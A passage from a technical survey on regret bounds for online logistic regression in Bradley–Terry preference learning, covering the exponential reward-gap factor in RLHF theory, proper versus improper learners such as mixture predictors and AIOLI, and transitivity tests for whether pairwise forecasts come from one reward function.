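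An infinite best score does not make regret infinite. If a wins every time, the best fixed gap has a total loss of zero in the limit, while Laplace's rule has a total loss of ln(T + 1) after T comparisons, or only 4.6 after 100. The question is harder with many items. Matsumoto, Hatano and Takimoto (2015), in *Online Density Estimation of Bradley-Terry Models*, study it directly for n teams that play a sequence of T matches, with one parameter per team. The log loss is not convex in their original parameters, so they switch to new ones in which it is. Lambert describes the usual change of this kind, which is to write a strength p as e^r and work with r.

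The region containing the new parameters can have infinite radius. Matsumoto and colleagues call this radius K, which depends on the match results, and add a mild assumption that guarantees it is finite. Under this assumption, gradient descent has regret of order √n × ln K × √T, and the Online Newton Step has regret of order n^(3/2) × K × ln T. In these bounds, K behaves like e^M, the longest odds, and ln K behaves like M, the reward gap.

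K can be very large even when it is finite. Matsumoto and colleagues show that it can be of order T^(n−1), and a small example makes this growth plausible. If four teams are ranked by strength, and each plays 100 matches against each adjacent team, with the stronger team winning 99, then every team has both won and lost. The fitted odds between adjacent teams are 99 to 1. The first and last teams never meet, but the fitted odds between them are 99³ to 1, or about 970,000 to 1, which is a reward gap of 13.8 or nearly 2,400 Elo points.

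When K is this large, the regret bound for the Online Newton Step grows at least as fast as T^(n−1). That makes it useless, because a learner that always predicts one half has regret of at most 0.69T. Gradient descent keeps a useful worst-case bound of order n^(3/2) × √T × ln T. Matsumoto and colleagues' algorithm is a version of Follow the Regularized Leader, which on each round chooses the parameters that minimize past loss plus a penalty. It doesn't need K as an input, and its worst-case regret is of order n^(5/2) × T^(1/3) × ln T. This bound grows more slowly in T than gradient descent's but has an extra factor of n. If the hidden constants are similar, it is better only when n is below T^(1/6), which for a million matches means fewer than ten teams.

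### The same exponential in human-feedback theory

Theorists who study learning from human feedback encounter the factor e^M for a slightly different reason. They want to recover the rewards or find the best item, and accurate forecasts are only a means to that end. A confident correct forecast is no problem for a forecaster, but it makes the size of the reward gap hard to estimate because the sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends.

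The weaker item wins about once in 150 comparisons if the true reward gap is 5 and about once in 1,100 if it is 7, so a few dozen comparisons would probably look the same in either case. Estimating a gap with a standard error of about 0.5 takes roughly 16 comparisons if the items are equally good and 88,000 if the gap is 10.

Pukdee and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error in the reward gaps that shows this effect. The bound is inversely proportional to σ(2B)(1 − σ(2B)), the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the possible reward gaps, where their B limits the reward itself. For B = 5, dividing by this slope multiplies the bound by about 22,000. They relate their result to an earlier bound on the error in w for linear rewards, from *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023).

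Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that, until 2025, every known guarantee for online RLHF under the Bradley–Terry model required a number of comparisons that grew exponentially with the maximal reward gap. Some researchers had conjectured that this was unavoidable. Chen and colleagues argue that large gaps are common in practice, for example when a question has only one correct answer, and they avoided the exponential growth by changing the opponent in the comparisons.

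In each stage of their algorithm, the language model is trained to beat a fixed opponent with high probability. The first opponent is the original model, and the improved model from each stage becomes the opponent in the next. Even against a weak opponent, each stage raises the model's reward by a constant amount, so after about M stages the opponent is nearly as good as the best possible model. Comparisons with it are then informative. Chen and colleagues prove that if a response's reward is at most 1 above its opponent's, its shortfall in reward from the best response is at most 20M times its shortfall in win probability.

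The number of comparisons in Chen and colleagues' guarantee grows as M^7. At M = 10 that is 10 million, far more than e^10, and M^7 does not drop below e^M until M is between 21 and 22. This comparison ignores constants and the other factors in the bounds, but it suggests that the result matters more as a proof that the exponential is avoidable than as an improvement at moderate gaps. The main theorem also assumes that the win probability is linear in a fixed set of features of the pair, whereas the usual linear model makes the log-odds linear. An appendix extends the result to more general models.

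They also tested the idea behind the method. When both responses in each training comparison came from the current model, the second round of training produced a model that beat the original 86.95% of the time, with an average reward of −3.35. When one response came from the original model instead, the win rate was nearly the same, 86.83%, but the average reward was lower, at −4.09. Win rates against the weak original model no longer reflected differences in quality. This evidence is limited because the averages printed for the third round show the opposite order and contradict the accompanying text, perhaps because two entries were swapped.

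*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) also replaces the exponential with a polynomial, but its regret grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), where β is the weight of a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. For β = 1, the regret grows as T^(2/3), faster than the √T of the earlier, exponential bounds. The paper conjectures that any method that removes the exponential must learn more slowly in this way.

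*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) belongs to a line of work that avoids the exponential by redefining regret as preference regret, the shortfall in the probability of winning. This is an easier target because a model that beats a weak opponent 99.9% of the time has almost no preference regret against it, even if the model's responses are far from the best available.

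Two papers from September 2026 still measure regret in reward. Both study dueling bandits, where the learner chooses which two items to compare and its regret is the reward it misses by not choosing the best ones. The algorithm in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) chooses the pair with the highest sum of estimated rewards plus a bonus for uncertainty about the gap between the two items. The algorithm in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) chooses the item that currently looks best, then an opponent that has a high estimated reward or whose gap to that item is still uncertain. In both results, the main term of the regret grows as √T and no longer contains the exponential.

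A lower-order term is still exponential in the reward range. Zhang and colleagues bound the number of rounds with large errors in the estimated gaps by a quantity that is exponential in this range but grows only logarithmically with T. The main term therefore dominates eventually, but if M is 10, √T does not exceed e^10 until about 485 million rounds. With fewer rounds, again ignoring constants, the lower-order term could be larger.

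These methods also depend on the learner choosing the opponents. In online logistic regression the learner can't choose the pairs, so the results for dueling bandits don't remove the factor e^M from that problem.

The papers define their exponents differently, so the same letter can refer to the bound on one reward or to the maximal gap.

| Source | Assumption | Maximal gap | Value of the symbol if rewards lie in [−5, 5] |
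|---|---|---|---|
| *Logistic Regression* | inputs of length at most 1, weights of length at most D | D | 10 |
| Pukdee and colleagues | rewards in [−B, B] | 2B | 5 |
| Ben Yahmed and colleagues | rewards in [−S, S] | 2S | 5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | rewards in [−B, B] | 2B | 5 |
| Chen and colleagues | rewards in [−R_max/2, R_max/2] | R_max | 10 |

### Reward gaps in trained models

Small research models reach reward gaps of 10. Lambert notes that reward models commonly use unbounded scores, so the usual design doesn't prevent large gaps. Pukdee and colleagues trained linear reward models on fixed internal states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, with 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets. The reward gaps between two responses, which they call margins, ranged from 8.8 for the dataset SHP to 11.3 for UltraFeedback. Read as log-odds, these gaps correspond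 to odds of about 6,900 to 1 and 77,000 to 1. The maximal gap M must be at least as large as a typical one, so e^M for these models would be at least in the thousands. Rewards inside commercial systems may have a different scale.

Odds this long can't be an accurate measure of certainty, because the four models put the wrong response first in 18% to 26% of pairs on a common test set labelled by a stronger reward model. The cause is probably the same as for an item that never loses. The internal state has 4,096 entries, so with 10,000 comparisons some weight vector probably gets nearly all of the training pairs right, and making that vector longer keeps lowering the training loss. The size of the gaps would then depend largely on how long training continued and how strongly the developers penalised large weights, and only partly on how decisive the human judgements were.

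## Proper and improper prediction, and the cost of committing to one weight vector

Second-order algorithms have a factor of e^M in their regret because the loss has almost no curvature where a forecast is confident and wrong. In 2012 McMahan and Streeter posed the open problem of whether another algorithm could achieve regret that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds T and as a modest power of M. The answer depends on whether the learner has to choose its weights before or after it sees the pair.

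### The order of moves

A proper learner plays each round in this order:

1. It picks a weight vector w of length at most B, using only the past rounds.
2. The pair arrives, with difference vector x.
3. The learner predicts σ(w·x), and then the judge picks a winner.

An improper learner receives x first and may then predict any probability. Gradient descent and the Online Newton Step are proper. A linear reward model that a developer fits and freezes before using it to predict new comparisons is also proper, provided that its weights stay within the norm bound.

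An allowed weight vector can often match an improper learner's forecast for any single pair, but matching its forecasts for several pairs may require different vectors. If a proper learner forecasts 0.80 for some x, which is log-odds of 1.4, it has to forecast 0.67 for x/2, because halving the input halves the log-odds. An improper learner can forecast 0.80 for x and 0.72 for x/2.

Choosing a weight vector before seeing the pair puts the learner at a disadvantage only when it doesn't know which pair is coming. If the same two items are compared every time, choosing early makes no difference. Laplace's rule, for example, then amounts to choosing one reward gap in advance, and it is proper as long as B allows that gap.

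### A hard sequence for proper learners

Hazan, Koren and Levy settled the question for proper learners in *Logistic Regression* (2014) by proving that, while T is below order e^M, every proper learner has regret of at least order √(MT) on some sequence with two or more features. Their proof uses three kinds of comparison, which the table lists for M = 10, with inputs of length at most 1 and weight vectors of length at most 10. The last two columns are for the weights (0, 9).

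| Comparison | Winner's features minus loser's | Share of rounds | Log-odds given to the winner | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | (0, 0.1) | 96% | 0.9 | 0.34 |
| Long, rightward | (0.71, −0.71) | 2% | −6.4 | 6.37 |
| Long, leftward | (−0.71, −0.71) | 2% | −6.4 | 6.37 |

No weight vector favours the winner in all three kinds of comparison. Favouring the winner in the short comparisons requires a positive second weight. The two long vectors add up to (0, −1.41), so favouring both of their winners requires a negative second weight. If the two long kinds are equally common, the best compromise is (0, 9), which favours the winner in the frequent short comparisons but has a large loss on the rare long ones. Its average loss is 0.578 per round, compared with 0.693 for always forecasting a probability of one half.

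Raising the first weight from 0 to 3 changes the winner's log-odds from −6.4 to −4.2 in rightward comparisons and from −6.4 to −8.5 in leftward ones. The loss is almost linear in the log-odds over this range, so the improvement in rightward comparisons nearly cancels the harm in leftward ones, and the first weight has little effect on the overall loss.

A slight imbalance between the two long kinds does matter. Suppose that 50.5% of the long comparisons are rightward. The weights (3, 9) then have a lower average loss than (0, 9), by about 0.0006 per round. If 50.5% are leftward, the same is true of (−3, 9). A learner needs roughly 10,000 long comparisons to tell which case it is in, because the expected surplus of the more common kind is then 100, which equals the standard deviation of the surplus. Long comparisons make up 4% of the rounds, so this takes about 250,000 rounds. By then, a learner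 that stayed at (0, 9) has a total loss about 150 higher than it would have had with the better weights.

More generally, if the imbalance is ε, the learner's ignorance adds order ε to its loss per round and lasts for order M/ε² rounds. An adversary who knows T can set ε near √(M/T), which makes the total excess loss of order √(MT). With a curved loss, the total would be much smaller. The imbalance would move the best weight by only order ε, and ignoring it would add order ε² per round, which sums to a constant by the time the learner can detect it.

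The limit on T arises because the nearly straight part of the loss still has some curvature, which is exponentially small in M but eventually outweighs a very small imbalance. With a single feature, the lower bound is weaker, at order M^(2/3) × T^(1/3), and Hazan and colleagues give a proper algorithm with regret of order M³ × T^(1/3).

The theorem is better evidence of how regret grows than of how large it is. The proof gives a regret of √(MT)/1,300, and the constants in its assumptions limit it to M above about 24.

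On these sequences, a learner that sees each pair before predicting can keep a separate tally for each of the three inputs and apply Laplace's rule to each. Its total loss over 10,000 rounds is about 20, compared with about 5,800 for the best fixed weight vector.

### Learners the lower bound does not cover

The theorem covers learners whose weight vectors stay inside the ball of radius B. On the two-dimensional sequences, using longer vectors doesn't help. When the two long kinds are equally common, the weights (0, 0.9M) minimize the average loss over the whole plane, and the rest of the argument doesn't depend on the length of the learner's vector.

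A nonlinear reward is a more promising way to avoid the extra loss. Suppose each input x comes from its own pair of items, with features x/2 and −x/2. The three inputs then involve six different items, each of which appears in only one kind of comparison. A reward function that scores each item separately can favour the winner every time, even if the learner fixes it before seeing the pair. The extra loss on these sequences therefore comes from committing to a reward that is linear in the given features, and the theorem doesn't show that every learner with a scalar reward must incur it.

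The construction also fails for one-hot features, because every difference vector has length √2 and an adversary has no short input to use. This proof therefore gives no lower bound for ordinary ratings with one score per item, though another construction might.

### Averaging probabilities instead of weights

Four years later, Foster, Kale and colleagues showed in *Logistic Regression: The Importance of Being Improper* (2018) how much a learner gains by seeing the pair first. Their algorithm is a mixture predictor, which keeps a distribution over weight vectors instead of a single one:

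1. It starts with the uniform distribution on the ball of radius B.
2. When a pair arrives, it computes σ(w·x) for every w in the ball and forecasts the average, weighted by the current distribution.
3. When the judge picks a winner, it multiplies the density at each w by the probability that w gave to this outcome, and rescales the result so that it adds up to 1.

The new distribution is the posterior, and the algorithm uses it in the next round.

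The short proof behind the regret bound starts from the definition of log loss. Because the loss is −ln(probability), e^(−loss) is simply the probability that a forecast gave to the outcome. The mixture's probability is the average of the individual probabilities, so

e^(−loss of the mixture) = average over w of e^(−loss of w).

A loss is 1-mixable if, for any distribution over forecasts, there is a single forecast whose e^(−loss) is at least the average e^(−loss) under that distribution for every possible outcome. For the log loss, the averaged probability meets this condition with equality, whichever item wins.

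A proper learner can't use this forecast because it has to average weight vectors instead of probabilities. Averaging weights gives a similar inequality only if we replace e^(−loss) with e^(−α × loss), where α is no larger than about e^(−M), the curvature constant from the previous section. With improper prediction, α can be 1.

The equations for successive rounds multiply together, because each round starts from the posterior that the last one left behind. After T rounds, the mixture's total loss is

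−ln(average over the starting distribution of e^(−total loss of w)).

If there were only N weight vectors, each with an equal starting share, this average would be at least 1/N of the value for the best one, so the regret would be at most ln N. The ball contains infinitely many weight vectors, but those close to the best one, w*, do almost as well.

The following calculation, derived here, makes this precise. Shrink the whole ball towards w* by a factor s. The shrunken copy lies inside the ball and takes up a share s^d of its volume. For every weight vector in the copy, the log-odds differ from those of w* by at most 2sM in each round, so its total loss is at most 2sMT higher. The regret is therefore at most d ln(1/s) + 2sMT. Setting s = d/(2MT) gives

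regret ≤ d ln(2MT/d) + d.

Foster and colleagues' theorem gives a bound of the same order, d log(BRT/d), with a larger constant. M is now inside a logarithm, so with 20 features, doubling M adds about 14 to the bound, whereas going from M = 5 to M = 10 multiplies the Newton step's bound by 148.

*Logistic Regression Regret* sharpens the result to a main term of (d/2) ln(M²T/d), which Bayesian mixtures with a wide Gaussian prior can reach. The coefficient falls from d to d/2 because the total loss rises with the square of distance from its minimum, so a larger neighbourhood of w* does nearly as well as w* itself. A matching lower bound shows that no learner of any kind can avoid a term of about (d/2) ln T when d is small compared with T.

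### The mixture with one feature

With a single feature and inputs between −1 and 1, the mixture is simple enough to work out by hand. The calculation is derived here. Let w start uniform on [−B, B], and suppose the first comparison has x = 1 and the first item wins. The first forecast was one half, by symmetry. The posterior density is now proportional to σ(w), so the forecast for another comparison with x = 1 is

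∫σ(w)² dw / ∫σ(w) dw, with both integrals from −B to B.

The denominator equals B. Since σ² = σ − σ′, the numerator is B − σ(B) + σ(−B), or B − tanh(B/2). The forecast is therefore

1 − tanh(B/2)/B.

For B = 5, the mixture forecasts 0.80. A learner that used the best-fitting allowed weight after one win would set w = 5 and forecast 0.993. If the first item then lost, that learner's log loss would be 5.01, compared with 1.62 for the mixture.

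For an input half as long, x = 0.5, the same posterior gives a forecast of 0.72. The forecast at x = 1 corresponds to w = 1.40 and the one at x = 0.5 to w = 1.88, so no single weight produces both. Averaging pulls probabilities towards one half, more strongly for long inputs, where predictions from the weights in the posterior differ more. This does not settle whether such forecasts still rank items consistently.

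### Computing the mixture

With many features, nobody can calculate the average over the ball exactly, so the algorithm estimates it from random samples of w. Foster and colleagues prove that this takes polynomial time but say their algorithm is not practical. Di Gennaro and colleagues give the total running time as order B¹⁸T³⁷. For T = 100 comparisons, that is about 10⁷⁴ steps, before multiplying by B¹⁸.

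Di Gennaro and colleagues reduced this to B³T⁵, up to logarithmic factors, without increasing the order of the regret. They start from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation B in every direction, as Kakade and Ng had proposed in 2005. Samplers that must stay inside the ball are slow because of its hard edge. The Gaussian avoids this problem and gives the posterior a single well-defined peak that standard samplers can explore quickly. Each round's sampling starts from the previous round's samples. The algorithm also moves the forecast slightly towards one half, since a sampling error could otherwise produce a probability near zero and a very large loss.

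At T = 10,000 and B = 5, the new running time is still about 10^22 steps. But Di Gennaro and colleagues report that a small, constant number of sampling chains works well in practice, which reduces the running time to order T². They tested this version on the first 2,000 examples of three public classification datasets, none of which consists of comparisons. After tuning, it had a lower average loss than gradient descent and the Newton step on all three. Its loss was similar to that of AIOLI, an improper algorithm that needs much less computation.

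### AIOLI

AIOLI comes from *Efficient improper learning for online logistic regression*, by Jézéquel, Gaillard and Rudi. It uses one weight vector per round but chooses it after seeing the pair. When x arrives, AIOLI finds the w that minimizes the sum of three parts:

- a quadratic stand-in for the loss of every past round
- the loss of the current pair, counted once as if the first item had won and once as if the second had: ln(1 + e^(−w·x)) + ln(1 + e^(w·x))
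- a penalty of |w|²/B²

It then forecasts σ(w·x). After the judge picks a winner, it adds a stand-in for the new round's loss. The stand-in matches the true loss in value and slope at the w just used. Its curvature is the square of that slope times e^z/(1 + M), where z is the log-odds the forecast gave the winner.

The Newton step sets this last factor to about e^(−M) in every round, whereas AIOLI makes it small only when the forecast was confident and wrong. With M = 5, AIOLI's factor is at least 1/6 whenever the forecast favoured the winner, while the Newton step's is about 1/148. Jézéquel and colleagues prove that a stand-in never exceeds the true loss at any allowed weight vector, so the regret measured on the stand-ins is an upper bound on the true regret.

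Without the two added losses, confident mistakes would still incur a large penalty. The sum of these losses is smallest when w·x is zero and grows roughly like |w·x|, so it pulls the forecast towards one half unless the past evidence is strong. One of the two is also the round's actual loss. If the forecast is badly wrong, the added loss for the wrong label was close to zero, so AIOLI made its forecast almost as if it had known the true outcome.

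In the one-feature example, after one win at x = 1 with B = 5, AIOLI chooses w = 0.84 for another comparison at x = 1 and forecasts 0.70. Without the two added losses, it would choose w = 4.1 and forecast 0.98. For a comparison at x = 0.5, it chooses w = 2.12 and forecasts 0.74. Its forecast is therefore higher at x = 0.5 than at x = 1, whereas any single positive weight would give a lower forecast at x = 0.5.

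Jézéquel and colleagues prove that the regret is at most

d(1 + M) ln(1 + TM²/(8d(1 + M))) + 1,

and the total running time is of order T(d² + M² ln T). They also ran simulations on Hazan and colleagues' one-feature construction, with the norm bound set to ln T. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the regret of ordinary regularised logistic regression rose in a straight line, which means that it grew as a power of T. The regret of AIOLI and of the mixture grew only as a power of ln T.

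### Comparing the guarantees

For d = 20, M = 5 and T = 10,000, the orders of growth give the following values with constants dropped.

| Learner | Type | Order of regret | Value | Order of total running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | proper | M√T | 500 | Td |
| Online Newton Step | proper | d e^M ln T | 27,000 | Td³ |
| Mixture | improper | d ln(MT) | 216 | M³T⁵ |
| AIOLI | improper | dM ln(MT) | 1,080 | T(d² + M² ln T) |

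A learner that always predicts one half has a regret of at most 6,931 here, so the Newton step's guarantee is useless. The guarantee drops below that learner's bound at about 46,000 rounds and below gradient descent's at about 120 million.

When the constants are restored, gradient descent with the right step size still has a regret of at most M√T, or 500, but AIOLI's full bound is 669. For the mixture, Foster and colleagues' stated bound is 783, the calculation above gives 190, and the main term in *Logistic Regression Regret* is 94. AIOLI's bound is therefore worse than gradient descent's in this example and becomes better only after about 24,000 comparisons. After a million comparisons, AIOLI's bound is about 1,220, compared with 5,000 for gradient descent.

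The lower bound for proper learners doesn't settle this example either, because 10,000 rounds is far more than e^5, which is about 148. A proper learner with much lower regret could exist for a gap this small. For large gaps, the theorem rules one out until T reaches order e^M.

### Unlimited gaps and a known pool of pairs

The mixture's regret still grows with ln M, and this is unavoidable for learners that see one pair at a time. Suppose each input is a point on a line, and the best predictor is a threshold where the first item wins to the right and the second wins to the left. An adversary can choose each new point midway between the nearest known points on either side of the threshold, then declare that the item the learner rated less likely to win has won. The learner loses at least 0.69 every round, yet some threshold fits all the outcomes. Each round halves the gap that contains the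 threshold, so the weights needed for a sharp enough transition double. A larger norm bound lets the adversary continue longer, and with no bound the learner loses at least 0.69 per round forever.

The trick fails if the learner knows all the points in advance. A threshold can split T points on a line in only T + 1 ways, or twice that if either side may be the winner. A mixture over these possibilities has a regret of at most ln(2T + 2), about 10 for 10,000 points, however steep the best predictor is.

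*Refined Risk Bounds for Unbounded Losses via Transductive Priors* (Qian, Rakhlin and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) extends this idea to any number of features. The learner has to know the set of inputs but not their order. The regret is then at most 6d ln(eT), however long the inputs or w are. For d = 20 and T = 10,000, the bound is about 1,225, which is more than the mixture's bound at M = 5 but does not depend on M.

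Their algorithm averages over experts, each with its own weight vector θ. If |θ·x| is greater than a threshold T, the expert predicts with certainty that the item with the higher score under θ will win. For all other inputs, it uses a mixture predictor that starts from a Gaussian distribution adapted to those inputs.

The expert built on the best w can safely predict with certainty, even under log loss. The total loss of the best w is at most 0.69T, because w = 0 already achieves that. So the best w can't have given the loser of any comparison a reward more than 0.69T above the winner's, and it is right on every input where the expert is certain. Experts that make a certain but wrong prediction get weight zero. At most (eT/d)^(4d) of the experts differ, so averaging over all of them adds only the logarithm of this number to the regret. The running time is polynomial in T but can be exponential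 in d.

This result applies when a developer has collected a fixed pool of response pairs and is waiting for the labels. It doesn't apply to the loop that Christiano and colleagues built, in which the outcomes of earlier comparisons influence which new clips the system produces.

Without a known pool, large gaps can still be harmless if some w favours the winner in every comparison by at least a fixed margin. Di Gennaro and colleagues show that the regret of their mixture then stops depending on B once B exceeds a threshold that depends on the margin. If the margin of a unit-length w is a tenth of the length of the longest input, the regret bound for 20 features is about 57 plus a term of order ln d.

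As B grows, the learner's forecast in this case approaches the share of directions of w that favour the first item, counting only directions that agree with every past outcome. With two features and one past comparison, for example, half of all directions remain. If the next difference vector is at 60 degrees to the first, two thirds of these directions favour the first item, so the forecast is 0.67. If the past comparison comes up again instead, the forecast is 1, which is safe only because we assume that some w fits every outcome.

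### When the judge's preferences drift

Regret against one fixed w is a poor standard if judges change their minds while labelling, as Lambert warns they may. In *Dynamic Regret via Discounted-to-Dynamic Reduction with Applications to Curved Losses and Adam*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the learner with a w that may change from round to round. They modify AIOLI by multiplying the weight of every past round by a factor β each round. With β = 0.99, a comparison from 100 rounds ago counts about 37% as much as a new one. The modified version still includes the current pair once with each possible label.

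The full algorithm runs several copies with different values of β and combines their forecasts, so nobody needs to know the speed of the drift in advance. Its regret is of order dM ln(MT) + √(dMTP), where P measures how much the comparison sequence of weight vectors changes in total. If the weights don't change, the second term disappears and AIOLI's usual rate remains. For the example above and P = 10, the second term is about 3,200, almost half the regret of a learner that always predicts one half, so the guarantee is useful only if the drift is slow.

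Xie and colleagues list two earlier algorithms whose regret grows more slowly with T, as T^(1/3) × P^(2/3). One has a factor of e^M, and the other takes on the order of d¹²T¹¹ + T²³ steps per round. Discounted AIOLI takes about d² steps per round, ignoring logarithmic factors.

### Independent data

Hazan and colleagues construct their hard sequences for proper learners by drawing every round independently from the same distribution, so independence alone doesn't remove the exponential factor. However, their judge doesn't follow a linear Bradley–Terry model. In the example with M = 10, the best weights give the winner log-odds of −6.4 in every long comparison. If the model were correct, upsets of that size would happen about once in 580 long comparisons.

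A model is well specified if some allowed w gives the true probabilities. This w rarely makes confident mistakes, so the straight part of the loss affects the fit much less. Jézéquel and colleagues credit Marteau-Ferey and colleagues (2019) with showing that regularised logistic regression, a proper method, avoids the exponential factor when the model is well specified and the data are independent. The result also requires conditions on the features and on w, and Jézéquel and colleagues caution that its constants may be arbitrarily large in the general setting that AIOLI handles.

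Hazan and colleagues describe an earlier result by Bach in 2013 that bounds the excess loss per comparison at order M⁴/(μT), where μ is the smallest curvature of the expected loss at the best w. This guarantee is good if μ is moderate, but the lower bound implies that, in the worst case, data-dependent constants such as 1/μ are exponential in M.

Guarantees for improper predictors can hold even if the model is wrong. Qian and colleagues convert their result for known inputs into one for independent data. They obtain an expected excess loss of order d ln(T)/T per comparison, for any distribution of pairs and outcomes and any length of w. Ignoring constants, that is about 0.02 for 20 features and 10,000 comparisons. Under mild extra assumptions on the inputs, a polynomial-time version has a slightly larger bound of order (d + ln T) ln(T)/T.

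## When pairwise probabilities come from one reward function

An improper predictor gives a probability for every pair, so a developer who wants a reward function has to look for one that fits those probabilities. The strict requirement is that the forecasts are Bradley–Terry representable, meaning that some function r on the items makes the log-odds of a over b equal to r(a) − r(b) for every pair. A looser requirement is that the items can be ranked so that the higher item in every pair has a probability of at least one half.

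A ranking is enough for best-of-N sampling, but training also uses the sizes of the gaps between rewards. Suppose an update makes a language model replace response b with an even gamble between a better response a and a worse response c. If the rewards of a, b and c are 3, 1 and 0, the average reward rises from 1 to 1.5. If they are 3, 2 and 0, the ranking is the same but the average falls from 2 to 1.5.

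### Three grades of transitivity

Several standards lie between a bare ranking and a Bradley–Terry reward. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, define three of them. Each applies to any three items where a beats b and b beats c with probability at least one half:

- Weak stochastic transitivity: a beats c with probability at least one half.
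- Moderate stochastic transitivity: a beats c with at least the smaller of the other two probabilities.
- Strong stochastic transitivity: a beats c with at least the larger of the two.

Weak transitivity is equivalent to the looser requirement. It holds exactly when some ranking, possibly with ties, agrees with every majority.

In the table below, a beats b 80% of the time and b beats c 60% of the time. Only the third probability changes.

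| Probability that a beats c | Highest grade satisfied | Bradley–Terry representable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | strong | no |
| 0.857 | strong | yes |
| 0.82 | strong | no |
| 0.70 | moderate | no |
| 0.55 | weak | no |
| 0.30 | none | no |

The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies the strong grade. If r(a) ≥ r(b) ≥ r(c), the gap between a and c is the sum of two nonnegative gaps, so it is at least as large as either. The sigmoid is increasing, so the same holds for the probabilities. The model also determines the third probability exactly from the other two. The odds in the table are 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, so the odds on a against c must be their product, 6 to 1, which is a probability of 0.857. A probability of 0.82 would still satisfy the strong grade, but no three rewards produce it along with the other two probabilities through the sigmoid.

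Statisticians also define strong transitivity as the existence of a ranking in which a higher item does at least as well as a lower one against every opponent. Aldous and Kolesnik (2018) could not find a published proof that the two definitions are equivalent, so they give one in *To stay discovered*. The row with 0.70 fails this second definition because b beats c 60% of the time, but c beats a 30% of the time and b beats a only 20%. When strong transitivity fails, which of two items does better can depend on the opponent.

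Pairwise probabilities can come from a single score and still not fit the Bradley–Terry model. Aldous and Kolesnik mention a model that replaces the sigmoid with the curve 1/2 + arctan(z)/π. If three items score 2, 1 and 0, this model gives a probability of 0.75 for each adjacent pair and 0.85 for the first item over the third. With the same adjacent probabilities, Bradley–Terry would require 0.90 for the first over the third. Thurstone's model and Christiano and colleagues' rule that allows for random answers are other examples. According to Okahara and colleagues, every model that applies a symmetric, increasing curve to score differences is strongly transitive.

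### The cycle test

Let L(a, b) be the log-odds that a beats b, so that L(b, a) = −L(a, b). The forecasts are Bradley–Terry representable if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle. For three items, this means

L(a, b) + L(b, c) + L(c, a) = 0.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, states the test for any connected set of compared pairs. Hamilton and colleagues trace the three-item version to a 1955 paper by Good, who required the odds of a over c to equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c. They also give an equivalent condition, which is that if the three results are independent, the cycle "a beats b, b beats c, c beats a" is as likely as its reverse. With 0.857 in the table above, each direction has a probability of 6.9%, whereas with 0.82 the probabilities are 8.6% and 6.6%.

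One half of the proof is that if a reward exists, the sum around a cycle is r(a) − r(b) + r(b) − r(c) + r(c) − r(a), which is zero because every term cancels.

For the other half, suppose every cycle sums to zero, and build the reward outward from one item:

1. Choose any item o and set r(o) = 0.
2. For another item a, follow a chain of compared pairs from a to o and add up the log-odds on the way. If the chain is a, b, o, then r(a) = L(a, b) + L(b, o).
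3. A different chain gives the same total, because going out along one chain and back along the other is a cycle.
4. For any compared pair a and b, one chain from a goes to b first and then follows b's chain to o. So r(a) = L(a, b) + r(b), which means that L(a, b) = r(a) − r(b).

The only free choice was r(o) = 0, so the reward is unique up to an added constant.

A forecaster has a probability for every pair, so checking the triangles that include o is enough. That still leaves 105 separate conditions for sixteen responses, which have 120 log-odds but only 15 free rewards.

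Observed win rates almost never satisfy the test exactly. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) uses the example of a survey in which 303 students in Vienna said which of two universities they would prefer for a semester abroad. Without undecided answers, St. Gallen beat Barcelona 144 to 134, Barcelona beat Milan 132 to 104, and St. Gallen beat Milan 140 to 135. These majorities agree with the ranking St. Gallen, Barcelona, Milan, but only weakly, because St. Gallen's 50.9% against Milan is lower than both other winning shares.

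The log-odds around this cycle sum to 0.07 + 0.24 − 0.04 = 0.27. If the answers were independent, the standard error of that sum would be 0.21, so the 0.27 could easily be sampling noise around a true sum of zero. Cattelan's fit of Thurstone's model to all six universities puts Barcelona just above St. Gallen (0.333 to 0.325), although St. Gallen narrowly won their direct comparison. This can happen because a fitted score depends on all of an item's comparisons.

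### Data without cycles

A dataset with two responses per prompt usually contains no cycles. Each response appears in a single comparison, so a reward of 0 for one response and the log-odds that the other is preferred for the other reproduces any forecast for that pair. Every forecaster therefore passes the cycle test on such data. Its forecasts may still be inconsistent when a third response to the same prompt is included, and best-of-16 sampling relies on 105 consistency conditions that these data can't check.

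*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that when annotators have different preferences, pairwise choices alone can't identify the mix of preferences among them. Identifying the mix requires rankings of three or more responses.

A reward can even fit every observed comparison perfectly and still rank the items wrongly. In an example derived here, item a beats b 52.5% of the time, a and b both beat c 73% of the time and d 88% of the time, and c beats d 52.5% of the time. These probabilities are strongly transitive, with a ranked first. Suppose judges compare only a with c, c with d, and d with b. The fitted reward is 1.0 higher for a than for c, 0.1 higher for c than for d, and 2.0 higher for b than for d, which reproduces all three observed probabilities. But it is also 0.9 higher for b than for a, so the model predicts that b would beat a 71% of the time. More comparisons of the same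 three pairs would not correct the error.

Tang and colleagues find the same weakness in Elo, which can misrank players under strong transitivity when matches are chosen arbitrarily. They prove that when all pairs meet equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores rank players by average win rate. This order is correct under strong transitivity but can be wrong under weak transitivity.

### Forecasts that depend only on the difference vector

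The mixture predictor and AIOLI use only the difference vector x of a pair. The following argument, derived here, shows that the strict requirement leaves such forecasters almost no freedom.

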